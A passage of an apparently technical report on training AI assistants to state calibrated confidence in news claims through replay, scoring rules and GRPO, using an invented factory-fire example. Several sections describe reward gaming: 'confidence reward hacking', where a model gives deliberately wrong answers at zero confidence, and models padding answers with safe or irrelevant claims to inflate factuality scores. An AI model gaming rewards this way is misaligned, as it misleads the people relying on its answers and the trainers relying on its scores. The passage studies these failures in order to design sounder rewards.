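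Such leaks can make a model look much better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions where a page had revealed the answer, a model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer itself.

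A leak of later information could also teach the model, over enough examples, to trust first reports more than it should. If an article from the first hour already gives the corrected death toll, the model earns a reward for repeating a first report with full confidence.

The safest protection is to save the search results before anyone knows the outcome. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded every two days what four search services returned for 150 open questions from prediction markets. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of the questions. Even with date filters, the new results nearly revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. The figure was 10% for the results saved beforehand, and most of those cases were false alarms or facts that were already public.

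Missing dates explain much of the difference. Only 37% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had a date. One service's filter removed every page with too recent a date but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results.

A trainer who has no saved search results can add a second filter after the search engine's own. In Ma, Ruan and colleagues' *OracleProto* (2026), a language model checks each search result for facts from after the cutoff before the forecasting model reads it. The checker isn't given the question or the answer, so its choices can't provide clues about the outcome. An audit found post-cutoff information in only 1.37% of the remaining results.

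That rate is low per result, but Ma and colleagues allowed the model up to four searches with five results each. If the leaks were spread at random, about 24% of full sets of 20 results would contain at least one. Many of those leaks wouldn't reveal the answer, and the rate is still far lower than with date filters alone.

Search engines can also leak later information through the order of their results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Even if every page was that old, the engine probably ranked them by what people found important later. Checking each page for later facts would miss this problem, but saving the original results avoids it too.

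The model's own memory is harder to control. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine models did much better on questions about events they had probably seen in training. Telling them to ignore everything after the cutoff removed only about half of that advantage. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned a later fact, so it was little help in detecting the problem.

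Some of the advantage could have come from easier questions, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended in September 2024. On questions about events after both models' training data ended, their scores were close. A trainer should therefore use events from at least a few months after the stated end of the model's training data, since Paleka and colleagues warn that the dates developers give are not exact.

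The clearest sign of leakage is a model that does much better on replayed questions than on live ones. Tao and colleagues' model had a Brier score of 0.224 with the saved search results and 0.080 with the leakiest set of filtered results. Even the prediction markets, which had more information than the models, scored much worse than 0.080.

### Wrong and changing verdicts

Automated resolvers can be right about 95% of the time on forecasting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent search the web and judge 1,499 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the 131 questions on which the copies disagreed. An expert checked 100 random questions by hand and found four mistakes, from which the team estimated an error rate of 4.9% (plausible range 1.6% to 9.8%).

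In two of the four mistakes, the resolver gave the wrong answer, once with yes and once with no. In the other two, it answered a question that nobody could settle from the permitted sources. The Gemini agents never called a question unanswerable, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the source was allowed. A resolver that never marks a claim as open is probably guessing on some claims.

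The resolver in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) was also right more than 95% of the time. About half of its apparent errors came from sources that contradicted each other, and the researchers couldn't settle those cases either. They discarded every question for which the resolver's answer differed from the source article's. For news about changing facts, that rule would wrongly throw out the reports that later proved wrong.

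A small error rate does the most damage when false claims are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are false and the resolver is wrong 2% of the time, for true and false claims alike. It will label 196 of the false claims "false", but also 196 of the 9,800 true ones, so half of the "false" labels will be mistakes. A trainer who can check only some labels by hand should therefore check a larger share of the "false" ones. In Bosse and colleagues' study, a careful check took 13 minutes on average, so 400 checks would take about 87 hours.

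Resolvers have particular trouble establishing that something did not happen. Bosse and colleagues describe a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no reports that it had, and wrongly took this to mean that it hadn't. A resolver for news could easily make the same mistake with a death toll that nobody corrected, so the rule for "true" should require positive evidence, such as a list of victims or an official report.

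Superseded claims can also get the wrong label. Suppose one of the workers injured in the fire dies in hospital in week two, bringing the toll to ten. "Nine people have died" was true on day two, but a resolver that compares it with the final toll will label it false. The resolver can avoid this mistake by checking separately whether the claim was true when made and whether it is still true. Many of the "false" labels in a collection probably belong to superseded claims if nearly all the "false" tolls are lower than the final ones, or if the share of "false" labels keeps rising however long the trainer waits.

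When thirty outlets copy one source, the resolver may treat the copies as independent confirmations, and the trainer may turn them into thirty training examples. Any mistake by the source would then count thirty times. Identical wording published within about an hour is a good sign of copying. Tao and colleagues merge near-identical search results and allow at most one question about each real event.

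All claims about the fire should go on the same side of the split between training and test material, including those from different outlets and different days. Otherwise, a training article about the revised toll would reveal the answer to a test question about the first toll, even if copies had been merged.

Even a carefully chosen label may later need to change. A court may convict the wrong person, and a higher court may overturn the conviction years after the trainer has closed the label. Waiting for every possible appeal would leave almost no accusations to train on. A more practical approach is to recheck a random sample of closed labels after a year and count how many need to change. If most of those are for accusations, the trainer can wait longer before closing labels on accusations and keep the same wait for other claims.

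The new verdict should go next to the old one, with its date and source, instead of replacing it. Paleka and colleagues mention a similar problem in finance. Enron, the American energy company, restated several years of earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers. Anyone who tests an investment strategy on pre-2002 data from those databases uses figures that no investor had at the time.

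## Scoring stated confidence once the truth is known

Once a claim has a verdict, a trainer can compare the verdict with the confidence the assistant stated earlier. A scoring rule turns this comparison into a numerical reward. Some rules that look sensible train a model to overstate its confidence, and even a good rule will do so if too many false claims are labeled "true".

### Scores that reward honesty

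Suppose the assistant gives a claim from the first hour of the invented factory fire a probability *p* of being true. The Brier score, which the previous section used for forecasts, is (1 − *p*)² if the claim proves true and *p*² if it proves false. Because a lower score is better, trainers use the negative of the score as the reward. Glenn Brier published the score in a weather journal in 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that the score gives forecasters a reason to state the most accurate probability they can.

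The proof takes two lines. If the claim's real chance of standing is *q*, the assistant can expect a score of

> *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
>
> = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the same whatever the assistant states. The term (*p* − *q*)² is a penalty that is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A score like this, whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe, is called a proper scoring rule.

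The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the assistant gave to the actual outcome, which is ln *p* for a true claim and ln(1 − *p*) for a false one. Its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

Absolute error, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is not a proper score, though it looks just as reasonable. The table shows an assistant's expected result under each score for a claim with an 80% chance of standing.

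| Stated confidence | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (closer to zero is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.18 | −0.64 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0.20 | unlimited loss | 0.20 |

If an assistant thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, it gets the best expected Brier or log score by saying 80%, but the best expected absolute error by claiming certainty. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives absolute error as its example of an improper score. A trainer who chose absolute error because it is easy to explain would teach the model to overstate its confidence.

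The honest assistant's score of 0.16 comes entirely from uncertainty that the assistant could not have removed with the evidence it had, so the score does not indicate bad work.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour flat assertion

Much of the training that teaches models to reason uses a simpler reward, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If a reported death toll of twelve has an 80% chance of being correct, "Twelve people died" and "Twelve people died, according to a first count that may change" both earn 0.8 points on average. Declining to answer earns nothing, so the caveat lowers the average score if the grader sometimes mistakes hedged answers for refusals.

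In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training with a right-or-wrong reward. They used questions that need facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. After training, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.37. These figures are consistent with a model that claims near certainty on every answer.

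The researchers then added a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence, *p*, to the reward. A right answer earned 1 − (1 − *p*)² and a wrong one −*p*². Accuracy was almost the same, at 62%, but the calibration error fell to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the right-or-wrong reward and 0.40 for the model before training. All these questions have settled answers, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to allow for missing evidence, but not that it can learn how far to trust an official's first count.

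The combined reward works because a model that honestly states its chance *q* of being right has an expected reward of *q* − *q*(1 − *q*), which is *q*². It therefore gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance honestly. Recent work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) still starts from this reward.

If the Brier penalty counts too much relative to the point for being right, a model can score better by giving a wrong answer. Suppose the penalty counts double. A model that states 30% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, on average. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows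 that it can arise on practical datasets. The paper also proves that the Brier penalty is safe as long as it counts no more than the point for being right. Adding a log score to that point is unsafe at any weight.

### From a score to a training signal

A reward of −0.25 means little unless it can be compared with the rewards for the model's other possible answers. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and the training software compares the rewards within that group.

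Suppose four sampled answers assign different probabilities to the claim that the former employee started the fire, and the newspaper that made the claim later retracts it because police have cleared him. The four Brier rewards average −0.41, and each answer's training signal is its reward minus that average. The last column shows what the signal would have been if the newspaper had not retracted the claim.

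| Stated confidence | Brier reward after the retraction | Training signal after the retraction | Training signal if the claim had stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.81 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| 70% | −0.49 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| 30% | −0.09 | +0.32 | −0.28 |

Training makes answers with a positive signal more probable, so this one retraction pushes the model towards 30%, even if 80% was a fair estimate on the day. Over many similar claims, 80% of which turn out to be true, the average signals are +0.08 for both 90% and 70%, zero for 50% and −0.16 for 30%. The 90% and 70% answers have the same average because they are equally far from 80%. If all four answers had given the same probability, every signal would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the claim.

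The original version of GRPO also divides each signal by the spread (the standard deviation) of the group's rewards, which spoils the incentive to be honest. In the example, the rewards are more spread out after a retraction than when the claim stands, so the division shrinks the signal from retractions more. The average signal becomes about +0.58 for 90% and +0.46 for 70%, so training now favors the overconfident answer.

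Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this bias reinforces itself. In a simulation with known probabilities, models trained with the division ended up stating the highest available probability whenever the true chance was above 50% and the lowest whenever it was below. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was almost identical, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

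With more than two possible outcomes, such as a toll that may rise, fall or stay the same, the distortion is harder to predict. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the spread can then make a model too confident, too cautious or biased towards particular outcomes. The remedy is still to subtract the average without dividing by the spread.

### What uncaught errors teach

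All of this assumes that the labels are right. Suppose instead that a trainer labels every claim "true" unless somebody corrects it. A claim is true with chance *q*, and if it is false, somebody catches the error with chance *d*. The claim gets the label "false" only if it is false and somebody catches it, which has a chance of (1 − *q*)*d*. It gets the label "true" with chance

> 1 − (1 − *q*)*d*

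A proper score rewards the model for predicting the label, so this is also the best probability for the model to state. For claims that are true 80% of the time, the result depends heavily on how many errors somebody catches:

| Share of false claims caught | What the model learns to say |
|---|---|
| All | 80% |
| Half | 90% |
| One in ten | 98% |
| One in fifty | 99.6% |

The last row is realistic for newspapers, which corrected about 2% of the flawed stories in Scott Maier's survey. A test labeled the same way wouldn't reveal the problem, because 99.6% of its claims would also be labeled "true" and the model would look perfectly calibrated.

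If two newspapers each get 20% of their claims wrong, but one corrects half of its errors and the other corrects only one in fifty, a model trained to count uncorrected claims as true learns to be 90% sure of the first newspaper's claims and 99.6% sure of the second's.

A trainer who knows *d* can correct the scores on average. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes surrogate scoring rules, which adjust a score for known error rates in the labels. Here, claims labelled "true" keep their usual Brier score, and those labelled "false" get a larger penalty to make up for the errors that nobody caught. If somebody catches half the errors, an answer of 80% on a claim labelled "false" gets a penalty of 1.24 instead of 0.64.

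If somebody catches only one error in fifty, the same answer needs a penalty of about 30. Only one claim in 250 would get that penalty, so a few corrections would dominate the training. A wrong value for *d*, the share of errors caught, would also do great harm. If 99.6% of labels are "true", the real share of true claims is 80% when *d* is 2%, but 60% when it is 1% and 90% when it is 4%. The adjustment seems practical when a trainer catches a good part of the errors and has measured how many. If newspaper corrections are the only way to catch errors, it would be better to pay people to check fewer claims.

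### Five proper scores compared

In theory, every proper score leads to the same honest answer, but training stops long before a model is perfect. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of score matters in practice. They trained five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 forecasting questions drawn from news events, changing only the reward. They then tested each version on 965 other questions and had it answer each one five times.

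Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score and two scores from the beta family, which lets the trainer choose where errors matter most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. The last column of the table shows how well the model ranks events. It is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

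| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (closer to zero is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ranking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
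| No training | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

Training helped whichever reward was used, but Beta(8,8) was clearly the weakest for calibration. For comparison, a forecaster who always gave 28.5%, the share of events that happened, would have had a Brier score of about 0.204.

The order of the other four rewards is uncertain, because the table shows only one training run for each reward and results vary by chance between runs. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each. The log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the two tied on ranking. The Brier-trained models' scores ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the best four rewards in the table.

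The Brier-trained and log-trained models did differ consistently in their kind of error across the repeated runs. The Brier-trained models picked up more information about which events would happen, and the log-trained models showed less random variation. Less random variation seems more useful for news, because an assistant usually answers a person once.

The researchers used one model and one set of questions, and they didn't tune the training settings separately for each reward. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training, and they built the questions with its proprietary software. They have a stake in showing that the training works, but less of a stake in which score performs best.

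Most published news claims are probably true, whereas most of the events these questions asked about did not happen. So the important differences for news are near the top of the scale, for example between 95% and 99%. The log score is more sensitive to those differences, but also to bad labels. If a resolver wrongly marks a true claim as false, an answer of 99.9% scores −6.9, compared with −0.69 for an answer of 50%.

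Turtel and colleagues limited such losses by restricting every probability to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Such a limit has a small drawback, which Ye and colleagues point out: the log score is no longer strictly proper at the extremes, because stating more certainty than the limit allows earns the same score as stating the limit itself.

A trainer who worries more about overconfidence than underconfidence can choose a proper score that penalises it more. Tan and colleagues describe one that gives *p* points for a right answer and *p* + ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. For a claim with an 80% chance of being true, saying 90% lowers the expected score about twice as much as saying 70%, while the Brier score penalises both equally. Stating its actual confidence still earns a model the highest expected score, but a model that hasn't quite learned to do this will tend to err on the side of caution, which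 would suit accusations against named people.

### Does late scoring punish bad luck?

A model can give a reasonable probability and still lose points. Levy (2026) illustrates this with a die in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. A model that correctly gives a six a one-in-six chance never earns the maximum reward, and whenever a six comes up, training favours answers that were sure of it. Levy therefore considers rewarding the model for matching the probability that the evidence supported at the time, rather than for matching the outcome.

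To compare the two approaches, Levy used school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model got feedback based on the right answer. Another got feedback based on a random draw of either 0 or 100, where a right answer of 60 gave a 60% chance of drawing 100. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75% of the problems right and the second about 65%, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for using the right format. In a separate experiment with real events, models trained on outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question.

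These results are weaker evidence against using outcomes than they seem. In a note added in October 2026, Levy explained that the experiments had divided rewards by their spread, which Bereket and Leskovec found causes overconfidence, and that this weakens the outcome-based results. A few hundred examples is also very little data when the labels are random draws.

Luck averages out over enough claims. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) proves that, under mild conditions, the average score against outcomes approaches the average score against the true probabilities. If each claim has an 80% chance of holding up, an assistant that says 80% needs about 110 independent claims before its lead over one that says 95% is usually distinguishable from chance. Training on thousands of claims should be enough for common kinds of report, such as first death tolls.

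For rare kinds of events, an estimate made at the time may be a better label than the eventual outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* uses a simple simulation to compare outcomes with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In the simulation, market prices are the better label when there are few similar events, and outcomes are better when there are many. The paper also describes a compromise, which counts a forecast as correct if it lies within 15 percentage points of the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the market price is 60% and the event happens, any forecast from 60% to 75% is correct.

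A model trained to match estimates inherits their mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that market prices reflect herding and thin trading, whereas an outcome is authoritative but gives little information about which step in the model's work helped. If a panel of journalists overestimates how reliable first death tolls are and gives them a 95% chance of standing, a model rewarded for matching the panel will learn to say 95%. Only outcomes could show that the panel was wrong. Most news claims also have no betting market, so somebody would have to pay for the panel.

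Scoring against outcomes also rewards the model for looking harder for evidence. Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's avoidable losses into two parts, one from failing to find available evidence and the other from misjudging the evidence it found. Suppose officials have already checked the shift list in half of all fires, and their count in those fires has a 95% chance of standing. In the other half they haven't, and the chance is 65%.

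| What the assistant does | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Finds out about the shift list and says 95% or 65% | 0.1375 |
| Doesn't look, and says 80% every time | 0.1600 |
| Doesn't look, and says 95% every time | 0.1825 |

The first 0.1375 is bad luck that no assistant could have avoided. Failing to look adds 0.0225, and overconfidence adds another 0.0225. A grader who judged the answer only against the articles the assistant had read would not count the failure to look.

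Grading on the day's evidence still makes sense for what a grader can check that day, such as whether the assistant quoted the officials correctly, but the assistant's stated confidence in their figure is better scored once the true figure is known.

### Safe claims and vague claims

A model can also improve its score by choosing easier claims. "The fire was at a factory" has perhaps a 99% chance of proving true, so a model that states its confidence honestly can expect a Brier score of about 0.01 on it. The claim about the toll has an 80% chance, which gives an expected score of 0.16. If the model adds nine claims as safe as the first to the one about the toll, its average falls from 0.16 to about 0.025, but the reader learns nothing new about the toll. Leaving the toll out would lower the average further.

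The combined reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* favours whatever is most likely to be right. That is what a trainer wants when the question has one answer, but an assistant summarising the news can choose which claims to make, so it can raise its reward by replacing an uncertain claim with a safer one about something else.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding only the share of correct claims made answers shorter and less detailed. When they also rewarded detail, one model answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward combined accuracy, the number of correct facts and a judge's view of whether the answer was better than the original model's. With it, they reported that the share of false claims fell by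 23 percentage points and the number of correct facts per answer rose by 23%.

Others have tried different penalties:

- *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalised answers with fewer claims than the original model's. This made answers longer, at some cost in accuracy.
- *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) charges a fixed cost for every claim and gives one point for each correct one. With a cost of 0.6, a claim is worth including only if its chance of being true is above 60%.
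- *Eat Your Precision* (2026) requires each part of an answer to be necessary as well as correct, which is the most direct protection against padding.

An independent check suggests caution about all such rewards. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026) rebuilt five published methods for making models more factual and tested them on a common model. None was significantly better overall than the model before training. With one of the five, the method of Chen and colleagues, 36% of the biographies produced contained true claims irrelevant to the question. The researchers showed that the usual measures of accuracy give credit for such claims. They gave Chen and colleagues' method only a tenth of its original training, so they didn't show that it fails with full training.

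For news, the trainer can avoid much of the problem by choosing the claims. If the trainer decides in advance that every answer about the fire must cover the toll and the cause, the assistant gains nothing from talking about the factory. An answer that omits the toll could get 0.25, the score for a 50% estimate, which is worse than an honest estimate would usually score.

Vagueness is harder to rule out, because it is sometimes useful. "Several people died" remains true when the reported toll falls from twelve to nine. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) trains models to replace uncertain claims with less specific ones, and finds that answers become more accurate as they become less specific. "About ten people" may still be useful to a reader, but "there were casualties" is much less so.

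A score for numbers can show how much vagueness is too much. The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to quantities. For a death toll, it amounts to asking, for every number, how likely the final toll is to be that number or lower, and adding up the Brier scores. Suppose a first count of twelve has a 70% chance of standing and a 30% chance of falling to nine:

| Answer | Expected score (lower is better) |
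|---|---|
| Certainly twelve | 0.90 |
| Anywhere from five to fifteen, all equally likely | 1.19 |
| 70% for twelve, 10% each for nine, ten and eleven | 0.68 |

The vague answer scores worst, although it is never wrong. The answer that gives the most likely figure and the direction in which it may change scores best, even though it doesn't identify nine as the only alternative.

### Turning prose into something a trainer can score

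People who ask about a fire expect an answer in sentences, so the trainer needs a way to get a probability from those sentences. The simplest way is to have the model add one. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model judged each sentence, and the reward was a form of the log score averaged over the answer, with extra rewards for qualities such as informativeness. The trained models were better calibrated than those using earlier methods, and about twenty times faster than methods that ask the model the same question repeatedly.

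One confidence score per sentence is too coarse for "Twelve people died in an explosion", because the toll is fairly reliable but the cause is doubtful. The method also doesn't penalise a false statement if the model gives it low confidence. An assistant could get a perfect score for repeating the neighbour's rumour with zero confidence, although some readers would remember the rumour without remembering its score.

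If the trainer hid the numbers from readers and showed only the prose, nothing would ensure that the prose conveyed the same doubt. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) assigns each hedging phrase a range of confidence levels that a reader might take from it, and rewrites answers with phrases that fit the intended level. A trainer could use these ranges to score ordinary sentences.

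Ambiguous phrases then lose points, as they should. Suppose a claim has a 75% chance of standing, and half of all readers take "probably" to mean 60% while the other half take it to mean 90%. Their average interpretation is correct, but their average Brier score is 0.21, worse than the 0.19 they would get if everybody had read "75%". The difference is the variance of their interpretations. But this list's ranges come from language models, and native speakers of different languages disagree about such phrases, so a trainer would want ranges from real readers.

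In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) reward an answer according to how well a reader can use it to make predictions, which avoids the need to translate phrases. They first taught Llama 2 7B to write long answers with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...", then rewarded it when a reader of those answers could give calibrated answers to related questions. In automated tests and tests with people, the model was much better calibrated than models trained only to be factual, with similar accuracy.

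In the fire example, a stand-in reader would see only the assistant's answer and estimate the probability that twelve people had died by 9:40. The trainer would score that estimate once the facts were known. If the assistant wrote only "there were casualties", the reader would have little basis for an estimate. Writing "Officials say twelve people have died" would no longer let the assistant avoid blame, because the reader has to judge whether twelve people had died, not whether officials said so.

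During training the reader has to be another language model, since people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. If that model has already learned that first death tolls often change, it may give a reported toll a lower probability even when the answer includes no caveat, and the assistant would earn the same reward for leaving the caveat out. A trainer could test for this by giving the same few hundred answers to people and to the model and comparing the probabilities they assign.

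## Training when the reward arrives weeks later

In the invented factory fire, the first death toll can be checked within a day, but claims about the arrested man can't be settled until week three. Until then, a trainer has no basis for rewarding the assistant's answers about him. Replay avoids the wait by using past events, and simulation does so by having another model make up what happens next. In live training, the trainer stores answers about today's news and waits for the facts.

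| | Replay | Simulated outcomes | Live training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Hide everything after a past date, let the model answer, score it against the known outcome | Let the model answer, let a simulator continue the story, score the answer in that light | Let the model answer, store the answer, score it when the verdict arrives |
| Wait for the reward | Minutes | Minutes | A day to many months |
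| Change in the model by then | Very little | Very little | Every update made during the wait |
| Main cost | Building an archive without leaks | Running the simulator and judge | Time, storage and questions that never resolve |
| Best use | Learning how reliable each kind of report is | Learning how answers affect readers | Learning from events that no model can have seen |

Nearly all the experiments on the first and third methods train models to forecast events, not to answer questions about news.

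### Why a stored answer goes stale

The training software works best on answers from the current version of the model, but after three weeks of daily updates, a stored answer comes from an older version.

Suppose the older version usually gave a 95% probability that an arrested suspect was guilty, and the current version usually gives 70%. If police later clear the suspect, penalising the stored 95% answer teaches the model little, because it now rarely gives that answer. The stored answers don't show whether 70% is better.

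GRPO, the training method from the previous section, partly corrects for changes in the model since it wrote an answer. It weights each word by the word's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. It also stops pushing a word further once this ratio has moved more than a set amount, often 20%, from 1 in the direction the reward favours. To use this correction weeks later, the trainer has to store the original probability of every word.

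The correction works for small changes but can miss large ones. If the current model is 1% less likely to choose each word of a 1,000-word answer, every ratio is 0.99, and the software treats the answer as nearly current even though the model is now about 23,000 times less likely to write the whole answer.

### Replay in Future-as-Label

Replay avoids stale answers because the trainer already knows the outcome when the model answers. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used replay to train Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. Each event resolved between a few days and several weeks after its question's cutoff.

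For each question, the model read articles from before the cutoff and wrote four answers, each ending in a probability. Training used GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the reward was the log score. The model was updated once for every 32 questions, so the final version's 160 updates amount to a single pass through the questions.

The researchers then tested the model on 500 more of their own questions and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, all with cutoffs in February 2025 or later. Lower numbers are better in every column.

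| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, own questions | Calibration error, own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, taking the median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, without this training | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

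Training on outcomes changed how confident the model was, and the trained model beat one seven times its size. Taking the median of seven answers from the original model made calibration slightly worse, so its errors were not just random variation between answers.

The Metaculus results are the stronger evidence because those questions came from elsewhere, so the model can't have learned their quirks as it might have with the automatically written questions. Its calibration error on the Metaculus questions was still 0.104, meaning its stated probabilities were off by about ten percentage points on average.

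The untrained model was also a weak baseline. Its Brier score was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% to every question. Part of the improvement may come from learning that most events people ask about don't happen. The equivalent lesson for news is that most published claims are true, which is useful but doesn't help an assistant decide which ones to doubt.

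Replay fails if the model has memorized the outcomes, and Qwen3's developers haven't published when its training data ends. But a model that had memorized many of these outcomes would have scored much better than 0.247 before training, so memorization probably had little effect.

Turtel and colleagues trained only on past events. They write that they are exploring feedback from a model in use, but did not test it in this study.

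### Naming the answer as well as its probability

A news assistant has to come up with a name or number itself before it can say how sure it is. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give both an answer and the probability that it was right. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. None of the questions had numerical answers, such as a death toll.

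A language model drafted about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and a second model checked and edited them until about 52,000 were left. More than 40% of the questions chosen for editing had contained the answer, and training on 30,000 uncleaned questions made the forecaster worse. The later version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, explains that such questions teach the model shortcuts.

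Creating the training questions cost about $2,200. The final training run took roughly 1,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, and all the experiments together took about 20,000 hours. A team that has to try several rewards may spend only a small part of its budget on the successful run.

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. The first, which rewarded only correctness, produced a badly calibrated model that scored worse than if it had given every answer zero confidence. The second was the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which the previous section showed is worth *q*² on average to a model that honestly states its chance *q* of being right. On a hard question, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average of only 0.0025, while answering "Unknown" with no confidence earns 0. The model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

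The third reward added one more point for a correct answer, so an honest guess earns *q* + *q*² on average. The 5% guess is now worth 0.0525, 21 times as much as before. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, accuracy rose, and the calibration score did not get worse.

This reward is dangerous for questions like what caused the factory fire. The correct answer is "unknown," but a model trained to guess would score better by naming an electrical fault at 5%, and it might also name a suspect. The reward makes more sense for details that somebody will settle, such as which hospital took the injured. For causes and suspects, a trainer could count "nobody has established this" as correct whenever it was true at the cutoff.

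Chandak and colleagues also found no notable difference between training on questions in date order and in random order. Verdicts on news claims arrive out of order, since some death tolls are settled in a day and some accusations only after a trial. If order matters little, the trainer can leave a claim out until its verdict is reliable and add it to a later batch. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so order may still have a small effect.

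The researchers also varied the evidence, giving the model between zero and five article excerpts for each question. A trainer could do the same with the fire, asking about it once with only the officials' statement and again with the revised count, so that the model learns to answer from whatever evidence it has.

The trained model, OpenForecaster 8B, scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, and on the academic tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, none of which involve forecasting. So learning from outcomes can affect how a model states its confidence on other subjects. A separate test is needed to show whether calibration also improves in answers about breaking news.

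The model also became more consistent in some ways and less in others. On questions about events up to 2028, a table shows contradictions between its forecasts falling by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, though the main text reports larger drops. But contradictions between a statement and its opposite grew by 46% and 37%. In the fire example, such a model might give "the count will stand" an 80% chance and "the count will change" a 35% chance. A trainer can check for this by asking the model both questions about the same toll.

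The format of the questions mattered too. When the researchers trained a model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, it hardly improved at open questions, where it had to supply the answer. Training only on open questions didn't help with yes-or-no ones, and a mixture worked best overall. Anyone training an assistant on news claims should therefore not rely entirely on yes-or-no questions such as "Is the toll of twelve correct?"

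### The drift towards certainty

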